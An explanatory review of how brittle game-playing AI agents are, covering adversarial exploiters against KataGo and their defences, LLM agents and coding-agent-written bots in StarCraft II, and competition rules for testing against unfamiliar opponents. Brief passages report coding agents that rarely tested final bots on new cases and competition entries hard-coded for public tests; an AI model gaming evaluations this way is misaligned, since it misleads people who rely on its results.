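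Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Public trials of other agents are therefore less reassuring. For example, we can infer little from the Generals.io agent's two months on the ladder about what an exploiter could find in millions of games.

### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already been using one of them since December 2022, starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made positions containing rings. The original exploiter soon stopped winning.

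As another defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against an exploiter and training the exploiter against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. They also built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo might judge large rings badly because its convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points.

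The researchers then trained new exploiters against each defended program:

| Defence | Exploiter's method | Program's search | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 visits | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring (exploiter from the last round) | 65,536 visits | 42% |
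| Nine rounds | Ring (separately trained exploiter) | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring (separately trained exploiter) | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

In the "gift" method, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot capture one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The method worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply. The other new exploiters all used rings that differed in size, location or the stones inside. Humans find these variants about equally easy to stop, but a program that had learned to stop one could still lose to the next.

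The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained exploiter won only 4% of its games when the nine-round program searched 4,096 positions per move, whereas the original attack on KataGo had worked against that much search. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any single exploiter took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, so they suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might work.

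The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks can't be the cause. The researchers suspect that self-play is, since an agent that only plays itself has little reason to explore positions it misjudges. They list training against a population of agents, like AlphaStar's league, as one method that might work better.

### League training in a fighting game

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, put league training to this test in Street Fighter, a real-time game between two fighters. They trained agents by several methods, froze the highest-rated agent from each and trained an exploiter against it. The table gives the exploiters' average win rates over three training runs:

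| How the frozen agent trained | Frozen agent on the left | Frozen agent on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Against the built-in AI only | 99% | 99% |
| Fictitious self-play | 100% | 95% |
| Two agents learning together | 96% | 91% |
| The same, with one learning faster | 96% | 90% |
| Best responses to mixtures of earlier agents | 97% | 88% |
| League training | 94% | 94% |

League training produced the highest rating of any method on the left side, but its agents were almost as easy to exploit as the rest. However, none of these agents was nearly as strong as KataGo. The built-in AI could defeat most of the best ones, and on the right side it had a higher rating than the league's best agent. The league also used far less computation than AlphaStar's and had no human games to learn from. The exploiters may therefore have won so often because the agents were generally weak.

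The games against humans are better evidence of brittleness. The players mentioned earlier from *Reinforcement Learning* beat these agents with blocking and low kicks, a plan so simple that a competent opponent would have adjusted to it.

### Would AlphaStar have had a similar weakness?

Hidden information gave agents little protection against exploiters in Pokémon battles, where both players choose their moves at the same time without seeing the other's choice. *VGC-Bench* (2025) trained exploiters against four of its strongest agents, and each exploiter won about 100% of its battles. The best-performing agent won some matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships, although strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games. Hidden information could still make a StarCraft agent harder to exploit, because the exploiter can't always see whether its plan is working.

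Training that aims for an equilibrium may help more. In Liar's Poker, the bluffing game in *Beyond Reasoning*, challengers won about 1.0 units per round against an early version of the agent but only about 0.25 against later ones. Liar's Poker is much smaller than StarCraft, though.

Switching between agents, as DeepMind did in December 2018, protects them only if their flaws differ. If an exploiter beats one agent 97% of the time and breaks even with nine others, it wins only 54.7% of games against a defender that picks among the ten at random. But if all ten share the flaw, it still wins 97%. Strong Go programs from different developers shared the weakness to rings. In Guo and colleagues' penalty shootout, an exploiter won about 80% of its games against an opponent that chose between two policies at random. AlphaStar's final version didn't switch between agents.

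StarCraft's speed and random variation would make a precise sequence of moves hard to repeat. But the ring method doesn't depend on a precise sequence, and neither did MaNa's repeated drops against AlphaStar.

Other differences between the games would make exploits more likely in StarCraft. StarCraft has far more possible situations than Go, so training covers a smaller share of them. AlphaStar also acted without searching ahead, and KataGo was easiest to exploit when it didn't search either. The exploiter that made KataGo pass too early stopped working once KataGo examined 32 positions per move.

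AlphaStar's exploiters also had little time to find weaknesses. Each attempt by a main exploiter lasted at most about 2% as long as a main agent's training, on the same number of processors. The ring exploiter used 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The comparison is rough, because AlphaStar's exploiters started from human play and some attacks on KataGo used much less computation. Still, with longer training, AlphaStar's exploiters might well have found weaknesses that the league missed.

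A trained exploiter could therefore probably have beaten a frozen AlphaStar most of the time. It is less likely that amateurs could have beaten that exploiter. A StarCraft player has to build an economy and survive early attacks before almost any plan can work, as the failure of Guo and colleagues' purely destructive exploiter suggests. So a successful exploiter would probably need to be competent, which would also make it harder to tell whether it won by using an exploit or by playing better.

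Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by starting games in the middle. Samvelyan (2024) did this with TiZero, a strong agent for a football video game, in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*. The method repeatedly changes the starting positions and keeps those from which another policy would do much better than TiZero. It found weaknesses all over the pitch, including trouble with the offside rule, without training a new opponent. But it doesn't show whether an opponent could create those positions in a normal match.

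### Does training against exploiters protect against new ones?

In StarCraft II, the protection depended on which exploiter the agent trained against. After training against the stronger of Guo and colleagues' two exploiters, the agent won or drew 89% of its games against that exploiter and 99% against the weaker one. An agent trained against the weaker exploiter won or drew 87% of its games against it, but only 4% against the stronger one. The researchers did not report training a new exploiter against either improved agent, a test that KataGo's defences failed.

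Peng and colleagues reported in 2025 that existing defences did not stop their neutral attackers. In cooperative games, training against an exploiter can also fail because an exploiter rewarded for making its partner fail may sabotage the task, which teaches the partner nothing. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, therefore require the exploiter to play in a way that would be best with at least one possible partner. This requirement makes no difference in a game like StarCraft, where one side's win is always the other's loss.

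In the resource-sharing experiment in *Learning to Contest*, training agents against a growing pool of exploiters also protected them against new exploiters trained in a similar way against the finished agents. But when conflict over the resources was especially wasteful, a simple opponent that always tried to take everything gained more than the trained exploiters, which the agents could deter by resisting.

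## Are language models that play or program strategy bots less brittle?

A hand-written bot contains only the responses its author thought of, and a learned agent has practised only what came up in training. A large language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, which probably includes StarCraft guides and forum posts, so it might recognise a cannon rush the first time it faces one and know how players usually stop it.

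Some researchers have a language model play by sending it a text summary of the game at intervals and carrying out the commands it returns. Others have the model write a bot's code, and the bot then plays without it. A model that gives commands could change its plan during a game, while a model that writes code can correct a mistake only between games.

### Models that give commands

*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a StarCraft II agent called StarEvolve. A language model plans by choosing commands such as "Build a Barracks", and a second step turns each command into exact orders for particular units. The agent also checks for impossible orders and broken rules of good play, and sends mistakes back for correction.

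The built-in AI has ten levels, and the top three cheat, for example by collecting resources faster. StarEvolve played 60 games at each of levels 6 and 7, split equally among the three races, with both sides playing the same race. Using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, it won 55% at both levels. After further training on the model's better decisions from winning games, it won 72% at level 6 and 73% at level 7. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, won 73% at level 6 without this training.

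Much of StarEvolve's success came from the planner and checks around the model. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B won only one of 60 games at level 7. Shen and colleagues also had their agents play one another, but the opponents were versions of StarEvolve and the same few language models with simpler prompts.

*Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (Ahn, Kim and Choi, 2025) describes HIMA, an agent that combines several models. The researchers trained three small language models on professional games, each on a different kind of army. During a game, each model proposes actions for the next three minutes, and GPT-4o-mini merges the proposals into one plan.

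Earlier language-model agents had each played only one match-up. Ahn and colleagues tested all nine match-ups, with 50 games at each level from 4 to 10. The table gives HIMA's win rates at level 5.

| HIMA's race | vs Protoss | vs Terran | vs Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 80% | 86% | 92% |
| Zerg | 48% | 84% | 50% |
| Terran | 28% | 4% | 32% |

Tests usually cover only Protoss against Zerg, HIMA's best match-up, in which it still won 82% of games at level 7 and 16% at level 10. As Zerg against Terran, it won 84% at level 5 but only 12% at level 6. Ahn and colleagues blame the poor Terran results on unit control, which their system leaves to simple rules. The results therefore show that HIMA was weak with some races, not that it was brittle.

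HIMA could react to surprises during a game by dropping its current plan and requesting a new one if it saw more than ten enemy units. An attack by ten or fewer, such as MaNa's drops against AlphaStar, would not trigger this rule. Each request took about 22 seconds, too slow for controlling a battle but short compared with the roughly three minutes a change of strategy takes. Language models may therefore be fast enough to change strategy in time, if they can detect when a change is needed.

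*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026; first presented at a 2025 workshop) describes the third agent, EpicStar. EpicStar stores 4,592 moments from five games that a hand-written bot won against the built-in AI. At each point in a new game, it looks for similar moments from the same time in those games and copies the action the bot took. The language model fills the gaps with its own suggestions.

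Wu and Hu ran 40 games for each model and level, except for GPT-4 Turbo, which played only 20. The maps differed from those in the memory.

| Model | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.5% | 15% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.5% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 27.5% |

Wu and Hu divided the games equally among five of the built-in AI's play styles. At level 6, EpicStar with GPT-4o mini won one of eight games against a rush, one of eight against an attack timed for a moment of strength, and ten of 24 against the other three styles. The samples are small, but they suggest that EpicStar had the most trouble when an early attack left little time to change plans.

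OpenAI released all four of these models in 2023 and 2024, so EpicStar's results are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

### What their opponents could not test

EpicStar played only against the built-in AI, and the other two agents played most of their games against it. Although HIMA also beat three earlier language-model agents 10–0 each, neither it nor the other two agents faced a human, a tournament bot or an opponent trained to beat them. The win rates of all three show how well they play against a scripted opponent that never searches for their weaknesses. *StarCraft+* similarly criticizes research on learned agents for relying on a fixed built-in opponent, which limits the variety of the tests.

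Competitions can have the same limitation. The *MicroRTS LLM Competition*, held in 2026, scores each entrant by its games against six known bots, including CoacAI and a simple worker rush. The organisers also record games between entrants, but these do not affect the score.

Results against built-in opponents may also poorly predict how agents do against each other. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen language models on twelve video games, including StarCraft II. Proprietary models did much better than open ones in the ordinary tests, but the gap narrowed when models played each other.

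### Predicting the opponent's strategy

*Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents SAP, a microRTS agent that tries to identify its opponent's strategy and choose a best response during the game. SAP describes every strategy by six settings, such as how many workers gather resources, when to build barracks, which units to produce and whether to attack or defend.

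The researchers had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, write 50 different strategies. They set 20 aside and had the other 30 play one another, then trained a small network on the results to predict which of two strategies would win. In a new game, SAP repeats four steps every 200 moves:

1. A program summarises what the opponent has done so far.
2. The language model estimates the opponent's six settings from the summary.
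3. SAP searches every possible combination of settings for the one that the network rates most likely to win.
4. The language model turns that combination into a plan.

On a small map, SAP won 90% of its games against the 30 strategies it had trained on and 95% against 20 held out of training. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher win rate to the held-out strategies being weaker. When the two groups played each other, the training strategies won 53% of the games and the held-out ones won 38%, with the rest drawn. On a larger map, SAP won about 88% of its games against both groups.

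The held-out strategies were new combinations of familiar settings, and the same language model carried them out. If an opponent did something the six settings don't describe, such as putting its barracks beside the enemy base, the agent would have to treat it as the nearest strategy they do describe. The maps also had no fog of war, which made strategies much easier to recognise than in StarCraft.

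SAP's games against thirteen existing microRTS bots are a harder test, because those bots did not choose from the same settings. Xu and colleagues report that SAP did better than two learned agents against four of the bots, including CoacAI, and slightly worse against two others. One of these was Droplet, whose early worker attacks had also troubled the first *Gym-μRTS* agent.

They also removed parts of SAP to see how much each contributed:

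| Version of SAP | vs training strategies | vs held-out strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Changes strategy only between games | 88.9% | 91.7% |
| Language model picks the counter by itself | 78.9% | 91.7% |
| No written advice on turning a strategy into a plan | 43.3% | 66.7% |

The human-written advice, such as where to put barracks and how to keep new units from blocking one another, made far more difference than the prediction network. Adapting during the game added only one to three percentage points. SAP therefore did well against slightly unfamiliar opponents mostly because it carried out its plans competently. The bandit in the 2026 microRTS agent had also contributed little.

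### The Orak challenge

A 2025 competition based on the Orak benchmark tried to stop entrants from preparing for one known opponent. In its StarCraft II task, a language model chose among 72 actions and had to beat the built-in AI. Teams could see their scores on a live leaderboard, but the organisers reserved hidden test cases for the final ranking. AIcrowd's *Clarifications on Prompts, Fine-tuning, Tool Usage, and Hidden Test Cases* said the hidden cases might use a different map or a different opponent race, difficulty or build order.

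One participant asked whether an agent could use advice extracted from its own earlier games. The organisers allowed it because they expected any method that worked only in familiar situations to do poorly on the hidden cases. Testing on hidden cases can thus replace a rule that would be hard to enforce.

The competition drew 117 teams. AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement* gives the StarCraft II scores of the top three in each division:

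| Division | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of up to 10 billion parameters | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Models of any size | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Only one of these six teams got full marks, and two scored zero. A score of 0.333 would fit one win in three games, so chance may explain much of the difference between teams. AIcrowd notes that final scores are typically lower than those on the live leaderboard, but it did not publish the two sets of scores side by side, so a low score could mean that an agent failed to generalise or that it was weak all along. The hidden cases may also have included stronger opponents.

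The review of entries gives more direct evidence of overfitting. Entries could be disqualified for routes, coordinates or scripted behaviour written specifically for the public tests. AIcrowd also gave no credit for a game in which an agent hardly used its language model, since a hand-written bot could have been playing instead.

### Bots written by coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can write, run and test programs by itself. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave such agents a description of StarCraft II, direct access to the game and an empty file. Each agent decided which practice games to play and when to stop. The finished bot then played 16 games on new maps without help from the model that wrote it.

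Newer models wrote much stronger bots. At level 7, the hardest at which the opponent doesn't cheat, bots by Claude Opus 4.8 won no games and bots by Claude Fable 5 won 59%. GPT-6 Astra wrote three bots for this level, which won 12, 16 and 16 of their 16 games. At level 10, Fable 5's bots won no games, while Astra's three won 16, 5 and 12 games. HIMA, which gives commands instead of writing code, won at most 16% of its games at that level, but it used a far older model, so the difference doesn't show that writing code is better.

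In one session, an agent noticed that its bot had nearly run out of time in a game it won. The agent replayed the game with extra logging and found that the army had no record of any enemy buildings, so it wandered around the map when ordered to attack. The agent added a systematic search with several squads, and the bot won the same game in a third of the time. A human author would have fixed a hand-written bot in much the same way.

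Huang and Xiao also tested finished bots at levels other than the one they were written for. Astra's best level 10 bot won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels, but Astra's level 7 bots won at most one of six games at level 10. The gains carried over to easier versions of the same opponent but hardly at all to the hardest one. Huang and Xiao report no games against tournament bots or humans, so even the best level 10 bot may have a weakness that the built-in AI never exploits.

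A test in an open-source version of Civilization, a turn-based strategy game, varied the conditions more widely. Astra's bots won every game in the one-on-one setting they were written for, but won 74% of the games that finished in seven other settings. Their win rate fell mainly when they faced a second opponent.

Revising a bot sometimes made it worse. One of Fable 5's bots for level 7 went from 12 wins in 16 games to none before recovering to 13. About twelve minutes into one session, Astra had a bot that won all 16 games, but the session's final version won 12.

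The agents also tended to check their work on cases they had already used. In 65 of 91 sessions of a simpler dungeon game, the agent never tried its final version on a new case. Huang and Xiao split some of these sessions in two and gave one half new test cases. With Fable 5, the half with new cases produced the better bot in all nine completed pairs, by an average of 12 percentage points. Opus 5 showed no clear gain, but most of its bots were already nearly perfect. Sonnet 5 didn't improve either, and some of its sessions never used the tests.

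### Revising code against opponents who also revise

Huang and Xiao's agents improved their bots against an opponent that stayed the same. In *LLM Skirmish* (2026), by contrast, five models wrote scripts that played one another in a simple real-time strategy game over five rounds. After each round, every model could study the records of its games and change its script. The tournament ran five times, producing 125 scripts and 250 games.

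The organisers then had all 125 scripts play one another. This measures improvement better than the tournament results do, because a script that only countered the previous round's opponents would gain little against the whole collection. From the first round to the last, the average win rate of Claude Opus 4.5's scripts rose by 20 points, GLM 4.7's by 16, GPT 5.2's by seven and Grok 4.1 Fast's by six.

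Gemini 3 Pro's scripts fell from a 70% win rate in the first round to an average of 15% in the other four. Its first scripts were short, rushed with cheap fighters, and did better than any other model's. In later rounds it loaded more of the earlier results into its working text than the other models did, and the organisers suspect that this confused it. The description implies that the 70% comes from games among all 125 scripts. If so, the drop can't be explained by rivals learning to stop the rush, and the original scripts must have won at least 56% of their games against those that the other four models wrote later. Gemini abandoned this simple rush even though the other models had apparently not learned to stop it reliably after four rounds of revision.

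*LLM Skirmish* calls Grok's short scripts brittle because some won 75% of their games and others only 6.5%. This spread shows that Grok was unreliable at writing scripts, but average win rates can't show whether any one script was brittle in the sense used here.

Other contests use similar rounds. In *CATArena* (2025), coding agents can learn from their rivals' strategies as well as from the results. According to Huang and Xiao, CodeClash also scores the code that agents build over a fixed number of tournament rounds.

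Bots written by language models have also entered open competitions, but so far they have done less well than bots written by people. Planet Wars is a small real-time strategy game in which players send ships between planets. In planet-wars-rts' *IEEE CoG 2025 Results*, GalacticArmada, a bot designed by a language-model system, placed third. The organisers randomised settings such as the number of planets and the speed of the ships, so entrants could not prepare for one fixed version of the game. In June 2026, Lucas wrote in *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE WCCI 2026* that people and reinforcement learning had still achieved the best results. TeamTitansV3, the 2025 winner, had just won again with a combination of rules and simulated outcomes.

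In StarCraft, the contribution of language models is harder to separate from that of developers. Even if Jay Scott is right about his rivals on the BASIL ladder, a bot's results don't show which improvements came from the model.

### Does faster revision remove brittleness?

A bot written by a coding agent can still lose to anything its code doesn't cover, like one written by a person. But a coding agent can revise its bot much faster. Facebook's team took weeks to improve CherryPi after its losses to SAIDA, whereas Astra's level 7 bots went from an empty file to about 14 wins in 16 games within an hour.

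The value of a quick repair depends on how fast opponents find new weaknesses. Suppose a bot wins 80% of its games until an opponent finds a counter, and only 10% after that. After each repair, the opponent needs 20 games to find a new counter.

| Games before each repair | Games to find the next counter | Bot's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30% |
| 5 | 20 | 66% |
| 5 | 200 | 78% |

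In the first row, the bot wins 16 of the 20 games before each new counter and five of the 50 after it, or 21 of 70 in total. Repairing it ten times as fast more than doubles its win rate, but the bot is just as brittle, because each new counter still works as well as the last. An opponent with a coding agent could also search for counters faster, which would cancel some of the gain.

In the last row, the repairs also make the next counter harder to find. That would actually make the agent less brittle, but it requires repairs that cover more than the exact attack that caused the loss. KataGo's defenders found such repairs difficult. A coding agent might do better if it can work out the general mistake behind a loss, as the agent with the wandering army did.

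To find out, researchers could freeze the bot after each repair and count how many games a new exploiter needs to beat it. Neither Huang and Xiao nor *LLM Skirmish* did this. The scripts in *LLM Skirmish* met each rival only once per round, so the results show whether the scripts improved but not how long it would have taken to find their next weakness.

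## How can an agent be tested against opponents it has not met?

Training a new exploiter against every version of a bot is a demanding test, but it takes a lot of resources, and most competitions have used methods that need fewer. Their organisers mostly wanted a fair ranking and steady progress, and few set out to measure brittleness, but many of their rules also test bots against unfamiliar opponents.

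### Round robins

A full round robin gives a win rate for every pair of bots, including the leaders against the weakest. Those games matter because a bot near the bottom may be the only one using a strategy that the leader can't stop. The CIG organisers considered switching to a Swiss system, which pairs entrants with similar scores. Čertický and colleagues point out that a Swiss system usually gives a similar ranking from fewer games, but the leaders would then seldom meet weak bots with unusual strategies.

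Ranking bots reliably takes many games. At AIIDE in 2015, tscmoo won 1,673 of its 1,890 games and ZZZKBot won 1,660, a difference of 0.7 percentage points. Two equally strong bots could easily finish one point apart by chance. According to the organisers' report, AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition (2015), the two would have swapped places if the tournament had stopped after the number of games played in 2014, and so would the bots in third and fourth place.

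A bad match-up is much easier to detect than a narrow lead. If a bot wins 80% of its games overall but only 10% against one opponent, ten games between them will usually reveal the weakness. AIIDE's 90 games per pair were more than enough. But a round robin can't show how a bot would handle a strategy that no entrant used.

The final win rate also mixes first meetings with later ones. Aiur, which chose its openings from saved results, had won 63% of its games after 20 rounds in 2015 and 73% after 90, so it must have won about 76% of its games in the last 70 rounds. Organisers could report the early rounds separately without running more games. Those results would come closer to measuring play against unfamiliar opponents, although some bots bring records from earlier tournaments.

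### Split pools and deleted records

In 2016, the CIG organisers changed the tournament format to stop bots from winning by exploiting the weakest entrants. They split the 18 bots into two groups at random and sent the top half of each group to a final round robin. Before the final, they deleted everything the bots had learned. They returned to a single group in 2017 because entrants did not seem to have changed their strategies for the new format, which also had little effect on the final results.

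Entrants had little reason to change their bots, because many sent nearly the same one to AIIDE, which usually followed soon after CIG and kept its single round robin. Even with unchanged bots, the format could have been a useful test. About half of each finalist's opponents came from the other group, so the two bots had not met in that tournament and had no saved results to use. Comparing their first games with later ones would have shown how much each bot depended on learning, but Čertický and colleagues do not report this comparison.

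### Older bots as reference points

In 2017, AIIDE automatically re-entered any bot that had won at least 30% of its games in 2016 and had no new version. Unchanged bots give organisers a fixed standard for comparing entrants from year to year. The top three bots of 2014 finished seventh, sixth and tenth in 2015, which the organisers took as a sign of rapid progress. But part of the drop may have happened because rival authors had a year to study those three bots and prepare for them.

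An old bot can also help an author notice that they have broken something, if a new version loses to an opponent the previous version used to beat. But testing against an old bot shows little about how an agent will handle unfamiliar opponents, because every author can practise against it. The 30% rule may even remove the most useful opponents. A bot that won only a quarter of its games but regularly beat the champion would drop out, even though the next champion should be tested against its strategy.

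The microRTS AI competition's *General Rules* (2025) list four fixed opponents: a bot that plays mostly at random, two simple rushes and a bot that searches ahead. Past winners may also take part. Entrants know about the simple rushes in advance, so beating one is weak evidence that an agent is robust, though losing to one is good evidence that it is brittle.

### Published source code

AIIDE has published every entrant's source code since 2011. According to Čertický and colleagues, this was meant to let newcomers start from an existing bot and let organisers find cheating without watching thousands of games. It was also meant to spread good ideas, so that each year's bots should be at least as strong as the previous year's.

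Publishing a bot also makes a much harder test possible, because anyone can play against a frozen copy as often as they like. Rivals who prepared for UAlbertaBot after 2013 could do this, but the results of such preparation become public only at the next tournament, where they are hard to separate from general progress. Sharing code also makes opponents more alike, so a field full of bots derived from UAlbertaBot or Locutus contains fewer unfamiliar strategies.

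The microRTS competition also requires entrants to publish their code, while the 2025 Planet Wars competition only encouraged it. Testing against a learned agent requires its trained network as well as its code, and DeepMind never released AlphaStar's network.

### Undisclosed maps

CIG kept its maps secret until 2015 to encourage bots that could play well on any map. AIIDE announced its maps in advance, as human tournaments do, so that entrants could use expert knowledge of them. The CIG organisers found that entrants usually did not exploit map knowledge, and they began announcing their maps in 2016. The tournament results support that finding, because the top three bots at CIG were also the top three at AIIDE each year from 2013 to 2015, though not always in the same order.

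This concerns hand-written bots. Learned agents can depend far more on the map, as the *Gym-μRTS* agent did, so there is a stronger reason to hide the maps in a competition among them than there was at CIG.

The microRTS AI competition uses ten public maps and some hidden ones, to discourage entrants from hard-coding a strategy for each map. But results on the hidden maps do not count towards the ranking, because the organisers know those maps and also want to enter bots. A bot that has memorised the public maps could therefore still win, although the full results would include its failures on the hidden maps.

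Testing an agent on an unfamiliar map, like randomising the settings in Planet Wars, mainly stops it from winning with memorised moves. It does not make the opponent unfamiliar.

### Ladders and ratings

A ladder can supply new opponents for as long as an agent stays online, but its ratings can be hard to interpret. Steamhammer's rating on the BASIL ladder fell even as the bot improved.

Many competitions rate agents with TrueSkill, which estimates each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after every game. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest for language-model agents that used TrueSkill in two stages. Entrants first developed their agents on an open ladder. The organisers then froze the agents, reset the ratings and held a final. Freezing the agents stopped entrants from adjusting them during the final, though entrants could still have prepared for opponents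 they had met on the ladder.

The organisers of the 2025 Planet Wars competition also planned to use TrueSkill. *IEEE CoG 2025 Specifics* (planet-wars-rts, 2025) reports that the ratings were unstable and often disagreed with both head-to-head results and average win rates. The organisers instead ranked the bots by average win rate and checked the order against the head-to-head results.

*League matchups* doesn't explain why the ratings were unstable, but its published results suggest a possible cause. Many bots won either all or none of their games in blocks of 20, probably because every game in a block used the same settings. A rating system that treats 20 nearly identical games as independent evidence will change the ratings too much.

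Average win rates also had a weakness. The table shows how three versions of the runner-up, NanaBoshi, performed against the three versions of the winner, TeamTitansV3.

| NanaBoshi version | Average win rate | Win rate against TeamTitansV3 |
|---|---|---|
| 08268 | 83.7% | 6–11% |
| 08270 | 80.9% | 3–6% |
| 08271 | 84.6% | 5–6% |

NanaBoshi lost badly to the only bot ranked above it, but its average barely reflects this. The average also depends on which bots are entered. If only one version of TeamTitansV3 had entered, the first NanaBoshi version's average, with each opponent counted equally, would have risen from 86% to 91%. Two early NanaBoshi uploads, which each won only two of about 5,000 games, also raised the other bots' averages.

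The choice of rating system affects how certain a result looks, even when the order doesn't change. Straka and colleagues recalculated ratings from all 173,776 ranked games on the Generals.io ladder during the agent's two months there. The agent came first under all six methods they tried. In the three based on Elo, a constant called K controls how many recent games a rating reflects. When ratings reflected about the last 40 games, the chance that another player was rated at least as highly as the agent was 0.3%. With only about the last ten games, the chance was 25%.

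### How many games are enough?

Suppose an agent plays n games without losing. If its true loss rate is q, the chance of this happening is (1 − q)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest loss rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Games without a loss | Loss rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 90 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The Generals.io agent beat Human.exe 13–0. From this, Straka and colleagues correctly conclude only that it should win at least 79% of such games. Even after 30 games without a loss, an agent could still lose one in ten later games.

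These figures are for the case where every game has the same chance of a loss. But a serious exploit is more likely to be something only a few opponents know. If one opponent in 200 knows it, the chance of meeting at least one in n games against randomly chosen opponents is 1 − 0.995^n. That is 14% for 30 games and 36% for 90. An agent would need about 600 games to have a 95% chance of meeting one.

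AlphaStar's final version played 30 ladder games with each race, or 90 in total. A weakness that affected only its Zerg network and was known to one player in 200 would probably not have come up. If it had, it would have added one loss to 29 others, and nobody would have had reason to notice. Even if one opponent in 200 used an exploit that always worked, a 68% win rate would fall by only about a third of a percentage point.

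One informed opponent who can choose to play the same agent again provides far better evidence. An agent that wins 68% of its games would lose five in a row to an ordinary opponent about 0.3% of the time, so an opponent who announces a plan and then wins five times with it has almost certainly found a weakness in the agent.

The announcement matters because if a thousand people each played the agent five times, about three would win every game by luck. A player who notices a winning streak afterwards should therefore repeat the plan in new games before calling it an exploit.

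### Held-out strategies

Researchers can also keep some strategies out of training and use them only for the final test, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's 17 validation agents. This test detects an agent that has memorised its training opponents, but it covers only strategies the researchers thought of. It also becomes less useful each time they change the agent in response to the results.

The number of strategies matters more here than the number of games. By the calculation above, an agent that beat all 17 strategies, even after playing a thousand games against each, could still fail against 16% of strategies from the same source. Strategies written by outsiders would make a better test, because they are less likely to share the researchers' assumptions.

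### Worst-case win rate

Since an average can hide one bad match-up, some researchers report an agent's lowest win rate against any single opponent in a fixed set. This can reverse a ranking. In the invented example of rushing, expanding and defending, the rusher had the highest average win rate against the field (63%) and the defender the lowest (43%). But the rusher's worst win rate was 25% and the defender's was 30%, so the defender ranks first by this measure.

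*AlphaStar Unplugged*, a benchmark for agents that learn StarCraft II only from recorded human games, includes a worst-case measure. Each agent plays seven opponents: the hardest built-in AI that doesn't cheat and six trained reference agents. The paper prints the measure as:

robustness(p) = 1 − min f(p, q)

Here f(p, q) is the chance that agent p beats opponent q, and "min" is the lowest value across the seven opponents. Read literally, the formula gives a score of 100% to an agent that lost every game to one opponent, yet the paper describes robustness as a score to maximise, equal to 1 minus exploitability.

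The published scores show that the formula is wrong and the description is right. The final AlphaStar scores 100% and the built-in AI 3%. Under the printed formula, AlphaStar would have to lose every game to one of the seven opponents. The built-in AI would have to win about 97% of its games even against its most difficult opponent, although several reference agents beat it more than 90% of the time. The scores make sense only if robustness is the lowest win rate itself:

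robustness(p) = min f(p, q)

This also fits the description if exploitability means how often the most successful opponent wins. The same appendix has the two ratings swapped in the Elo formula, so the explanation is probably a mistake.

The table compares the five best agents apart from the final AlphaStar. The paper does not tabulate average win rates, but an Elo rating fitted to results against the same opponents ranks agents in the same order.

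| Agent | Worst win rate | Elo | Win rate vs built-in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with search | 50% | 1,578 | 95% |
| AlphaStar Supervised, fine-tuned | 44% | 1,545 | 94% |
| Emphatic Offline Actor-Critic | 43% | 1,563 | 97% |
| Offline Actor-Critic | 43% | 1,548 | 98% |
| Fine-tuned Behavior Cloning | 36% | 1,485 | 95% |

The fine-tuned AlphaStar agent ranks fourth by Elo and second by worst win rate, but its one-point lead there could easily be chance. Worst win rate differs more clearly from the results against the built-in AI in the last column. Offline Actor-Critic did best against the built-in AI, but at least one reference agent beat it more often than not. MuZero Supervised scores exactly 50%, probably because it is one of the reference agents and an agent wins about half its games against a copy of itself.

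Average and worst results can differ far more than this, as they did for the copy of AlphaStar that Huang and colleagues compared with ROA-Star.

A worst-case measure needs more games than an average does, because the lowest of many results is often low by bad luck. If an agent's true win rate is 50% against each of 20 opponents and it plays each one ten times, its lowest measured win rate will be 20% or less about two-thirds of the time. With 100 games per opponent, its lowest measured win rate will be 35% or less only about 3% of the time.

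The measure also depends on the choice of opponents. The six reference agents in *AlphaStar Unplugged* share a network design and learned from the same collection of human games, so they may have similar habits and miss the same weaknesses in the agent being tested. AlphaStar's perfect score shows that none of them could beat it, as expected, since it trained with far more computing power.

### New exploiters and informed players

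Training a new exploiter against an agent extends the worst-case measure to opponents that don't exist yet. Confirming an exploit takes few games. The Go exploiter won 36 of 50 games against KataGo at its deepest search, which would happen only about 0.1% of the time if the two were evenly matched. Finding an exploit takes much more work, so researchers who fail to find one should report how much training their exploiter had.

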